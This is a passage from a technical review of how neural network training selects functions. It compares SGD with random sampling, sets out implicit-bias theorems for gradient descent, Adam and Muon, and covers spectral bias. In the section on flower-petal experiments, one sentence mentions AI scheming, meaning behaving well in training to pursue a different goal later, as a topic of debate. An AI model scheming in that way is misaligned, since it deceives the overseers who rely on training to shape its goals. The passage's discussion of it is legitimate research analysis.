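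However, Chiang and colleagues compared SGD with guess and check only on networks with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights. They acknowledged that SGD would do "much much better" without this restriction, because most of the networks from guess and check have higher loss. But reaching a lower loss may be what SGD contributes, and comparing at equal loss would hide that contribution.

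Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which is unusually large. Large weights give large outputs, so as soon as the network classifies every example correctly, the loss is already tiny and the gradient almost disappears. Training stalls with some examples barely on the right side of the boundary between classes. Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 2,000 networks and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7:

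| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD from standard starting weights | 96.3% |

The scale of the weights made no difference to guess and check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a constant doesn't change which class a ReLU network chooses. So the prior over functions was the same in both SGD rows, but SGD still gained almost 13 points from better starting weights. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, which already fitted the training data perfectly, and further training improved almost all of them. In this experiment, the functions that do best on new images take up only a small part of the volume that fits the training data.

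Peleg and Hein then separated the effects of width and depth. They reasoned that a change to the network must work through the architecture if it affects guess and check as well as SGD, and through the optimiser if it affects only SGD. Wider networks did better under SGD but about the same under guess and check, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Wider networks trained with SGD also left more space between the examples and the class boundary. Extra depth made guess and check worse and either hurt SGD or failed to help it, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since their training sets had at most 32 images.

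Whether the preference is due to SGD or to the network depends on the set-up. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the network is essentially a product of weight matrices. They proved that guess and check generalises worse as width increases, eventually doing worse than gradient descent, and that it generalises better as depth increases.

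### What more data changes

In theory, guess and check should do well once it has enough examples. Suppose a random draw computes the target function with probability p. Guess and check then needs at most about 1/p draws on average, so in effect it chooses among about 1/p candidate functions. The number of examples needed to rule out the bad candidates grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, roughly 1,400 examples are enough to reduce the error to 5%, however many parameters the network has. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved a result of this kind for data without noise in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. According to *Deep lifts* (2026), earlier proofs don't cover deep networks with continuous weights, or noisy labels in a general setting.

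Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested for this effect of data experimentally. They noticed that Peleg and Hein had used very few examples, while Yang and colleagues (2026), who used many more, had found that typical fitting networks often did at least as well as SGD. To cover the dataset sizes in between, they studied networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. An algorithm from statistical physics estimated how many settings of the weights give each combination of training and test accuracy. It takes a random walk through the settings and steers away from combinations it has already visited often, so it also reaches the extremely rare settings that fit all the data. Some runs took more than three weeks.

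These are the test accuracies for the smallest network on MNIST, this time with all ten digits:

| Training images | Random sampling | Training with small batches | Training on all images at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

Gradient training's lead shrank as the training set grew, both in this comparison and in most of the others that Pakman and colleagues ran. They conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias matters more as data accumulate. Mingard and colleagues had seen something similar. The two probabilities they compared matched more closely with 20,000 training images than with 1,000.

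The conclusion depends somewhat on how we measure the lead. With 30 images, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as training on all the images at once. With 600, it made 2.2 times as many, even though the gap in percentage points had halved. Compared with training on small batches, random sampling's error ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. The experiment stopped at 600 images, so it can't show whether either gap would close with more.

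Pakman and colleagues also object to treating the volume hypothesis as a basic explanation. Whether a function does well on new data depends on those data, so the network alone can't determine whether functions that generalize well occupy more of its parameter space. They treat a preference for simple functions as more basic because it can be a property of the network alone.

### The volume around a trained network

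Both ways of sampling start from random parameters. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead start from a trained network and estimate how much of the nearby parameter space behaves in much the same way. This gives the probability that a random draw would land in that neighbourhood, and its negative logarithm can serve as a measure of complexity in bits. They found smaller neighbourhoods around networks that had overfitted, meaning they fitted their training data but did badly on new data.

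Measuring the volume around one solution is useful because it works for networks that guessing would never find. But it gives the volume of only one neighbourhood, and every function has many, partly because swapping two hidden units and their connections leaves the function unchanged. A small volume around one solution is also no evidence that SGD reaches it in proportion to that volume. Testing that would require comparing volumes with how often actual training runs reach each function, as Mingard and colleagues did.

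### Does the noise in SGD matter?

If SGD does add a bias, the randomness of its batches is an obvious possible source. Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed this randomness by computing every gradient on the whole training set. Peleg and Hein report that this did about as well as SGD once Geiping and colleagues added explicit regularisation (extra terms in the loss that favour some parameters over others). So good performance doesn't require noise, but it may still require a bias from the optimiser, because the added terms could be having the same effect that the noise had.

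Pakman and colleagues ran both kinds of training on their networks without such a replacement. Training on all the images at once gave the higher average accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons, though many of the differences were within the variation between runs. In 2019, Huang, Emam and colleagues, in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained an image network with eleven gradient methods and two that use no gradients. Every method produced a network that did far better on new data than a linear model, so the network's advantage here doesn't depend on one particular optimiser.

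These experiments go through the same training data many times. Language models see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times. This changes the role of noise, since each batch is new and the model can't memorise a small fixed set. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas et al., 2023) tested single-pass training on images and text and found that small batches had no advantage except that each step takes less computation. This result is more relevant to pretraining than the MNIST results, and it counts against the idea that gradient noise selects a special kind of function. It doesn't show what the gradient itself favours, which is a question for theorems about the optimiser.

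### Path dependence

Even if SGD matched random sampling perfectly, two runs could end at different functions, just as two random draws can. The Bayesian-sampler hypothesis describes how often each function appears over many runs, but anyone who trains a single large model gets only one draw.

For language models, the differences between draws can be large. McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, fine-tuned many copies of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies shared pretrained weights and training data and differed only in the random choices made during fine-tuning. They scored nearly the same on test examples of the kind they had trained on. But on examples designed to expose reliance on superficial cues, such as word overlap between the two sentences, some copies did far better than others.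 So the training data and the pretrained model did not determine how the copies would treat unusual sentences.

More recent work on whether networks forget their starting point is more reassuring, but it concerns a different kind of variation, the scale of the starting weights. Das and colleagues found that their image classifiers lost accuracy when the starting weights were large. With a low learning rate, SGD depended on the starting scale as much after 5,000 passes through the data as after 300. Raising the learning rate helped. With batches of 16 images, a tenfold increase reduced the spread in accuracy from 22.8 points to 9.7, and a hundredfold increase reduced it to 4.5. Combining the tenfold increase with a penalty on large weights reduced it to 0.3.

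Das and colleagues explain this with a kind of clock that measures forgetting better than the number of passes does. For plain SGD it is

$$T = \frac{1}{b}\sum_k \eta_k^2$$

where b is the batch size and η_k the learning rate at step k. Because the learning rate is squared, multiplying it by ten makes the clock run a hundred times as fast. Going from 300 passes to 5,000 advances it only about 17 times as far. A penalty on large weights has its own clock, which runs in proportion to the learning rate and the strength of the penalty.

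McCoy and colleagues' results are consistent with the effect disappearing under a well-tuned recipe. Das and colleagues varied the scale of the starting weights and averaged over ten random seeds, so their measure leaves out differences between seeds. They also tested on images like those in the training set, and McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies also agreed when tested on examples like their training data. Das and colleagues cite evidence that the random seed can affect language models in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

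### From small networks to frontier models

Every direct comparison between SGD and random sampling here used a small classifier that got all its training examples right. A language model in pretraining never predicts all of its training text perfectly, so there is no set of perfectly fitting functions to sample from. One can instead weight each parameter setting by its loss, as Dziugaite and Roy (2025) did in theoretical work that *Deep lifts* describes. Estimating how often a model with billions of parameters would end at each function would be much harder. Mingard and colleagues needed up to a million training runs for 100 test images, and they estimate that doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of runs needed.

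Architecture and data probably also matter more than the choice of optimiser for large models, since many optimisers behave alike on small ones. But this is a claim about average performance. The BERT copies show that models with the same average performance can follow different rules on unusual inputs, which a comparison of test scores would not reveal.

Later stages of training start from pretrained weights, so the functions near those weights matter, rather than the prior over functions of a randomly drawn network. Pretraining has already shaped which functions are nearby.

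Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, also removes the assumption of a fixed training set, because the model generates the attempts it learns from. The formula for P_B(f|S) requires the same training set S for every run, so it doesn't apply here. If a model never tries some strategy, that strategy never earns a reward, so two runs that differ slightly at first can go on to learn from quite different data. These differences leave more room for path dependence than in any of the image experiments, and a close match between SGD and random sampling on MNIST is no evidence that two reinforcement learning runs would end at similar functions.

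## What has been proved about gradient descent's preferences?

For several simple kinds of model, mathematicians have proved which solution gradient training reaches among those that fit the data. The solution usually minimises some quantity, such as the size of the weights or the rank of a matrix. The choice of quantity depends on the optimiser and on how the model is built from its parameters.

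### One equation and three solutions

Take a model with two weights and one training example, whose inputs are 1 and 2 and whose target is 5. The model fits whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, so infinitely many pairs of weights fit. The loss is half the squared error, and training starts at (0, 0). If r = w₁ + 2w₂ − 5 is the error, the gradient is

$$\nabla L = r\,(1, 2)$$

Gradient descent therefore always changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁. The weights stay on the line (c, 2c), and they fit the example when 5c = 5, at (1, 2). This line meets the line of solutions at a right angle, so (1, 2) is the solution closest to the origin, meaning it has the smallest Euclidean norm, √(w₁² + w₂²). Gradient descent from zero reaches the smallest-norm solution in any linear model with squared error, and from another starting point it reaches the solution nearest to that point. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017),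 in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, note that momentum (averaging over past gradients) and random batches don't change this.

Sign descent uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Here both signs always agree, so the weights stay equal and training ends at (5/3, 5/3). Of all the solutions, this one has the smallest maximum weight, because lowering either weight means raising the other to keep w₁ + 2w₂ equal to 5. Adam ends at the same point if we leave out the small constant it normally uses to avoid dividing by zero. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. The gradient of w₂ is always twice that of w₁, but the division cancels the factor of two, so both weights move by the same amount.

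We can also keep gradient descent and change the parameters. Write each weight as w = u² − v², and start every u and v at the same small number α. The model can still compute exactly the same functions. But the gradient for u is now proportional to u itself, so u grows exponentially, and it grows twice as fast for the input that is twice as large. With very small steps, the weights follow

$$w_1 = 2\alpha^2 \sinh(s), \qquad w_2 = 2\alpha^2 \sinh(2s)$$

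where s rises from 0 until the example fits. Starting from α = 1, training ends at about (0.92, 2.04), from α = 0.1 at (0.16, 2.42), and from α = 0.01 at (0.02, 2.49). The limit is (0, 2.5), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

| Method | Solution | Euclidean norm | Largest entry | Sum of absolute values | Output for inputs (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
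| Sign descent or Adam | (5/3, 5/3) | 2.36 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| Gradient descent on u² − v², tiny start | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Each solution is best by its own measure, and the last column shows that they are different functions.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out what the u² − v² model minimises for every starting scale, provided that training with infinitesimally small steps reaches a perfect fit:

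$$Q_\alpha(w) = \alpha^2 \sum_i q\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4 + z^2} + z\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{z}{2}\right)$$

When α is large, q behaves like a square, and training finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. When α is close to zero, q is nearly proportional to the absolute value, so training approximately minimises the sum of absolute values. The difference matters most when only a few of many inputs affect the target. In that case, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs when minimising the sum of absolute values, but in proportion to the number of inputs when minimising the Euclidean norm.

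Gradient descent can need exponentially small starting weights to get close to the smallest sum, though. If we change the equation to w₁ + 1.1w₂ = 5, the two weights grow at nearly the same rate. For w₂ to end up a hundred times as large as w₁, α has to be about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Woodworth and colleagues suggest this is why experimenters have struggled to produce the limiting behaviour. We may therefore learn little about a network with ordinary starting weights from a proof about the limit of small ones.

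### Margins

Classifiers usually train with a logistic or cross-entropy loss, which approaches zero as the outputs grow but never reaches it. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger, so they grow forever, although only their direction affects which class the model chooses.

Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction converges to the one with the largest margin, meaning the largest distance between the boundary and the nearest training example. The weights after t steps are

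$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

Here ŵ is the weight vector with the smallest Euclidean norm that gives every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. The term ρ(t) grows far more slowly than log t, if at all. The theorem requires that a linear boundary separates the classes, the loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does, and the steps are small enough. The starting point doesn't matter, unlike in the regression example.

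The proof depends on the loss's exponential tail. A correctly classified example with output z contributes about e⁻ᶻ to the gradient, so an example with output 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with output 20. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary determine almost the entire gradient, and training moves the boundary away from them.

Convergence is extremely slow. The loss falls as 1/t, but the distance to the final direction typically falls as 1/log t. To halve that distance, we have to square the number of steps, so after a thousand steps it takes a million to halve it and a trillion to halve it again. We therefore can't tell from a theorem about the limit how close a real training run gets. In an image network that Soudry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the error on held-out images fell only from 9.1% after 400 passes through the data to 8.9% after 4,000.

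Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to many deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks are homogeneous if they have no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input). Lyu and Li assume a loss with an exponential tail and a network that already classifies all its training examples correctly. They prove that, as training continues, a smoothed version of the margin, measured relative to the size of the parameters, never decreases.

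Lyu and Li's theorem for deep networks is weaker than the linear one. Maximising the margin in a deep network is a problem with many local solutions, and they proved only that the parameters approach a direction that satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which generalise the requirement that the slope is zero at a minimum. Such a direction needn't have the largest margin, or even be a local maximum. For ReLU networks, the proof also covers only infinitesimally small steps.

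The normalised margin also grew slowly in Lyu and Li's experiments. On MNIST with a constant learning rate, it was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, and the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

A transformer isn't homogeneous, because of its residual connections, and pretraining never reaches the perfect fit the theorem assumes. Even where the theorem applies, it describes the norm of the parameters rather than the function the network computes. Soudry and colleagues point out that a nonlinear network can have many equivalent solutions with the smallest norm, so further biases probably determine which one gradient descent reaches.

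### Low rank, and an example that no norm explains

Matrix completion means filling in the missing entries of a table, such as the ratings people would give to films they haven't seen. The filled-in values are often accurate if the completed table has low rank, meaning that every row is a combination of the same few patterns. To use gradient descent, we write the table as a product of two or more matrices and train their entries until the product matches the known ratings. This product is a linear neural network in which each matrix is a layer and there are no nonlinear units.

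According to *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020), Gunasekar and colleagues found that gradient descent tends to produce low-rank tables when the starting values are close to zero, even though nothing in the loss favours low rank. They conjectured that gradient descent minimises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches its independent directions). Arora and colleagues later found that adding layers made the completed tables more accurate when the true table had low rank, and conjectured that no norm describes what gradient descent minimises.

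Razin and Cohen proved the second conjecture with a table that has one missing entry:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The nuclear norm and the Euclidean norm are both smallest when x = 0. But suppose the product of the matrices starts with a positive determinant, as it does in half of all random starts. Razin and Cohen showed that with infinitesimal steps and suitably balanced starting matrices, the determinant can't change sign. Late in training, the two entries on the other diagonal are close to 1, and the bottom-right entry is a small number ε. The determinant is then roughly xε − 1, which is positive only if x is larger than about 1/ε. So x grows without limit as ε shrinks towards 0.

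Every norm of the table therefore goes to infinity, while the table gets closer to having rank 1. Its rank is 2 for any x, but when x is very large, one singular value is about x and the other about 1/x. The argument doesn't require the known entry to be exactly zero. If the bottom-right entry were 0.01, x = 100 would give a rank of exactly 1, and Razin and Cohen's lower bound on the norm would be finite but still high.

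Razin and Cohen propose that gradient descent minimises rank. Their proof covers linear networks. They also found low-rank solutions in experiments with a type of nonlinear network that multiplies signals. For other nonlinear networks, researchers first have to define the rank of a function.

*Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) found a bias towards low-rank weight matrices in a wide range of networks. The bias was stronger with smaller batches, higher learning rates and more weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), and it disappeared without weight decay. Low rank had only a marginal effect on performance on new data. The bias comes from weight decay, which programmers add deliberately, and it applies to the stored weights rather than to the completed table in Razin and Cohen's example.

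### Flat minima

Another popular idea is that SGD prefers flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and that these minima do better on new data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 work. The original motivation was description length, since we can round the weights at a flat minimum without much harm and so need fewer digits to write them down. But this argument only counts the digits of a given network's weights, and a much shorter program might compute the same function.

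Dinh and colleagues objected that networks computing the same function can differ in flatness. Consider a network with one input, one ReLU unit and one output, with positive weights p and q. For a positive input x it computes pqx, so it fits an input of 1 and a target of 1 whenever pq = 1. If the loss is half the squared error, its largest curvature at these solutions is p² + q². This is 2 when (p, q) is (1, 1) and just over 100 when it is (10, 0.1), although both networks compute the same function.

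Dinh and colleagues proved that the same rescaling can make a minimum in a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp. We can therefore make either of two functions the sharper one, regardless of which does better on new data. Flatness can also be defined as the size of the connected region with nearly the same loss. This definition doesn't distinguish between the minima they studied, because the region around each one includes all its rescaled copies and so has infinite volume.

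However, training reaches some rescaled copies more easily than others. Near a minimum with curvature h, a gradient step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and ends farther from it than it started. With η = 0.1, the limit on h is 20, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). *Strong convexity-guided hyper-parameter optimization for flatter losses* (2024) reports that Wu and Su (2023) showed that SGD escapes exponentially fast from low-loss regions that are too sharp.

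Flatness might still predict performance among the networks that training finds. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio, 2024) reviews earlier work and reports that the flatter minima favoured by SGD generally do better on new data, and that SGD's preference for them strengthens as the learning rate rises relative to the batch size. Scherlis and Belrose's finding that overfitted networks have smaller low-loss neighbourhoods is consistent with this. These are correlations, and the learning rate and batch size may also affect performance in other ways. The correlations don't make flatness a good measure of how simple a function is.

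### What noise adds

Noisy labels make SGD drift towards flat minima, and we can calculate this drift in the network with weights p and q. Suppose the target is 1 on average, but each training step uses a value slightly above or below it. If r is the error pq − y at some step, the update is p → p − ηrq and q → q − ηrp. Squaring and subtracting gives

$$p^2 - q^2 \;\to\; (1 - \eta^2 r^2)\,(p^2 - q^2)$$

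With clean labels and a perfect fit, r is zero and the weights stop moving. With noisy labels, r keeps fluctuating, so p² and q² get closer at every step, while pq stays near 1 and the function barely changes. The weights end up near (1, 1), the flattest solution. With a learning rate of 0.1 and errors of ±0.1, the difference between p² and q² halves only about every 6,900 steps.

In other models, the drift changes the function. An example is the earlier problem, w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, with each weight written as u² − v². At a solution with no negative weights and both v's equal to zero, the largest curvature is 4(w₁ + 4w₂), which is 40 at (0, 2.5) and 20 at (5, 0). With label noise and a small learning rate, SGD first approaches (0, 2.5) and then slowly moves to (5, 0). The noise shrinks u₂ four times as fast as u₁ because its effect depends on the square of the input, but the corrections that maintain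 the fit make u₂ grow only twice as fast as u₁. The flattest solution, (5, 0), has a larger Euclidean norm, largest entry and sum of absolute values than any solution in the table, and its output for inputs (1, 0) is 5, compared with 0 for (0, 2.5).

Random batches can have a similar effect when the network can't fit every example exactly. Beneventano and colleagues studied inputs that are irrelevant, meaning unrelated to the target and uncorrelated with the relevant inputs. For deep linear networks with squared error, they proved that each step multiplies a first-layer weight W on an irrelevant input, on average over batches, by a factor that is at most 1:

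$$W \to \left(1 - \eta\, a\, m - \frac{\eta^2}{2b}\, a^2 c^2\right) W$$

Here m is the average square of the input, a measures how strongly the later layers respond to the hidden unit, c depends on how the input varies, and b is the batch size. The last term appears only in mini-batch SGD. It grows with the learning rate and shrinks as the batch size increases.

Full-batch gradient descent also shrinks these weights but often stops early. Once the later layers ignore a hidden unit, a is zero and the unit's incoming weights stop changing. Beneventano and colleagues bounded the probability that full-batch training clears all irrelevant inputs from the first layer of a simplified network in which each input has its own chain of units. With two layers and ten irrelevant inputs, that probability is below 1 in 1,024. In the linear version of this network, mini-batch SGD usually clears them all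 if noisy labels or an imperfect model keep the weights changing. Das and colleagues cite this work to support their clock for SGD.

The result is mainly about where a network stores information. In experiments with nonlinear networks, full-batch and mini-batch training reached similar losses, but small batches left much cleaner first-layer weights. This does not apply to inputs that are zero throughout the training data, such as the corner pixels of MNIST images. The gradient for their weights is always zero, and Beneventano and colleagues found that these weights go to zero only with weight decay. Without it, the network's output for an image with something in the corner would depend partly on the random starting weights.

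### Adam and Muon

Developers train almost all language models with Adam, its weight-decay version AdamW, or the newer Muon (Gronich and Vardi, 2026, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*). For each weight matrix, Muon takes the running average of the gradient and sets all of that average's singular values to 1, so the update is equally large in every independent direction.

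A small example shows how much this matters. Arrange four weights in a 2 × 2 matrix, start at zero, and require that 2w₁₁ + w₁₂ + w₂₁ + 2w₂₂ = 6. Gradient descent, Adam and Muon reach, in that order,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adam minimises the largest entry, which is 1. Muon minimises the spectral norm (the largest singular value), which is 1.5 in its solution and 2 in Adam's. Adam's solution has rank 1 here and Muon's has rank 2. Minimising the largest singular value doesn't push the others towards zero, so gradient training doesn't always prefer low rank.

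*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports a related difference in real networks. Weights trained with Muon had a notably higher stable rank, a measure of how evenly a matrix uses its directions, than weights trained with Adam. The paper hypothesises that the optimisers' different biases cause the mismatch when developers pretrain a model with Adam and fine-tune it with Muon. Its proofs replace Adam with sign descent and omit momentum from Muon.

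Gronich and Vardi extended the margin theorems to Adam and Muon with momentum. Adam without its stabilising constant approaches a KKT point of a margin-maximisation problem, with the margin measured relative to the largest single weight. For Muon, the margin is measured relative to the largest singular value of any weight matrix. If Muon trains some parameters and Adam the rest, the margin is measured relative to a combination of the two norms. In their experiments, the margin that training maximised also depended on the optimiser.

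The proofs cover homogeneous networks that classify examples into two classes and whose output varies smoothly with the parameters, which excludes ordinary ReLU units. They assume infinitesimal steps and a suitably decaying learning rate. They also assume that the direction of the parameters converges to one that classifies every example correctly, but Gronich and Vardi don't prove that this happens.

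Adam's stabilising constant shows how fragile such results can be. Gronich and Vardi describe a 2021 theorem by Wang and colleagues, who kept the constant and found that a version of Adam without momentum favours the Euclidean margin, like plain gradient descent. If training continues forever, the gradients become so small that the constant dominates the division and Adam stops rescaling them. Real training ends long before that, so later researchers removed the constant. The theorems with and without the constant are both correct, but they describe different limits. For AdamW, Xie and Li (2024) showed that the solution satisfies the KKT conditions for minimising the loss itself with a cap on the largest weight.

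Baek and colleagues (2025), cited by Gronich and Vardi, showed that Adam can have a different bias when it processes examples in fixed-order batches than when it uses the whole dataset at each step. Pretraining always uses batches, so even the theorems for linear models may not apply to it.

### The quantities in the theorems

| Training and model | What becomes small |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero, linear regression | Euclidean norm of the weights |
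| Gradient descent, linear classifier (Soudry and colleagues) | Euclidean norm needed for a given margin |
| Gradient descent, homogeneous network (Lyu and Li) | the same norm for all parameters, up to the KKT conditions |
| Gradient descent on u² − v² (Woodworth and colleagues) | sum of absolute values or Euclidean norm, depending on the starting scale |
| Gradient descent on a product of matrices (Razin and Cohen's example) | distance from the lowest rank, while every norm grows |
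| SGD with label noise, the small models above | curvature of the loss |
| Mini-batch SGD, deep linear network (Beneventano and colleagues) | first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs |
| Adam without its constant (Gronich and Vardi) | largest single weight for a given margin, up to the KKT conditions |
| Muon (Gronich and Vardi) | largest singular value for a given margin, up to the KKT conditions |

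None of these quantities is program length. Suppose two linear functions each take a hundred inputs. One adds up all the inputs, so every weight is 1. The other has weights drawn at random between −1 and 1 and stored to ten decimal places. A very short program computes the sum, while a program for the other function has to list a hundred random numbers. The random weights have a Euclidean norm of about 5.8, compared with 10 for the sum, and their largest absolute value and sum of absolute values are also smaller. If both functions fitted the training data, minimising any of these three norms would favour the one with the longer program.

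Musat's theorem connects the smallest possible weight norm to Kolmogorov complexity, but the margin theorems for deep networks guarantee only convergence to a KKT point, whose norm may be much larger.

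## What do networks learn first, and which shortcuts win?

The theorems about norms and margins describe where training ends if it runs long enough. Most experiments on the order of learning find that networks fit slowly varying, nearly linear patterns before intricate ones. A network is most likely to still rely on an early pattern at the end of training when that pattern is enough to predict all the labels, because training then has little error left to reduce by learning anything else.

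### Why smooth patterns come first

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found a setting in which we can calculate the order of learning. As a network's layers get wider, each parameter needs to move less to fit the data. In the limit of infinite width, the output responds to these small changes as a linear model's would. A gradient step that corrects the output for one input x′ then also changes the output for another input x, in proportion to

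$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

The neural tangent kernel between two inputs is large when the same parameters strongly affect the network's outputs on both. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel stays fixed throughout training.

Take two training examples with nearly identical inputs. Suppose K is 0.505 for each example with itself and 0.495 for the pair, and the loss is half the sum of squared errors. Each gradient step then multiplies the sum of the two errors by 1 − η and their difference by 1 − 0.01η. The numbers 1 and 0.01 are the kernel's eigenvalues. The two patterns of error, "the same on both examples" and "opposite on the two examples", are its eigenfunctions. With small steps, the error e along any eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ shrinks as

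$$e(t) = e(0)\, \exp(-\eta \lambda t)$$

Suppose the targets for two inputs are 3 and 1, both outputs start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. After 46 steps, the outputs are about 2.0 and 1.9. Only 1% of the error in their average remains, compared with more than 95% of the error in their difference. Removing 99% of the error in the difference takes about 4,600 steps. Similar inputs usually have similar gradients, so a network learns what neighbouring inputs have in common long before it learns what distinguishes them.

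For a sample of 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue, 0.0457, belongs to an almost constant function, and that the next two are 0.00108 and 0.00078. The error along the first function therefore shrinks about 42 times as fast as the error along the second. They suggest this as a reason to stop training early, since the slowest components are typically the noisiest.

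*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists assumptions the formula requires besides great width, including an infinitesimal learning rate and parameters that barely move from their starting values. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a similar result for two-layer ReLU networks of large but finite width. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, gradient descent learns low-degree polynomials faster than high-degree ones, and needs fewer examples and narrower networks to learn them. When the input dimension d is large, the paper's lower bound on the eigenvalues falls by a factor of about d for each extra degree.

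The architecture also affects which functions are easy to learn. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that two-layer ReLU networks without bias terms can't learn some simple low-frequency functions. On a circle, for example, these networks can't represent a wave with three cycles, although they can approximate one with four.

### Sine waves and flower petals

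Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) named the preference for low frequencies "spectral bias" in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles over the input range. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest.

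This order isn't specific to SGD. Rahaman and colleagues found it using Adam on all the data at once, so random batches can't explain it. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports the same bias with quasi-Newton methods, which use an estimate of the loss's curvature as well as its gradient.

Rahaman and colleagues also made small random changes to the weights of trained networks. The changes damaged high frequencies much more than low ones, which suggests that functions with strong high-frequency components occupy little volume in parameter space. This would favor low frequencies under random sampling as well as under gradient descent.

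Another of their experiments shows that a network may not keep the function it learns first. They added high-frequency noise to the labels of MNIST images and trained a network only on the noisy labels. After about 200 steps, the network closely matched the clean labels. As training continued, it fitted the noise too, and its error relative to the clean labels rose again. Stopping at about step 200 would therefore have produced a smoother function than training for longer.

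Whether a function is low-frequency depends on how we represent its inputs. Rahaman and colleagues placed the training points along a flower-shaped curve in the plane and varied the number of petals. With more petals, the network learned rapid oscillations along the curve more easily, because a function that varies slowly across the plane can still rise and fall many times along a curve that keeps moving in and out. Writers who use spectral bias to argue against scheming (good behaviour in training for the sake of a different goal later) need to specify which inputs the frequency refers to.

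The flower experiment also gave an example of path dependence. Two networks that differed only in their random starting weights both got nearly all the points on a 20-petalled curve right but disagreed over much of the rest of the plane.

The relation between frequency and performance is more complicated in larger image classifiers. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) found spectral bias in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But changes to training that improved accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images tended to raise the frequency of the learned function overall, while lowering it near examples of each class. A function can be rough elsewhere and still smooth near the data, so a single average over all inputs doesn't show its smoothness there.

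### From linear to more complex

Frequency is hard to measure for images, so Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared networks with simpler classifiers instead. Let F be the network's answer, L the answer of a linear classifier and Y the true label. The mutual information I(F;Y) measures how much the network's answer tells us about the label. I(F;Y|L) measures how much it adds once we know the linear classifier's answer. The part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains is then

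$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y|L)$$

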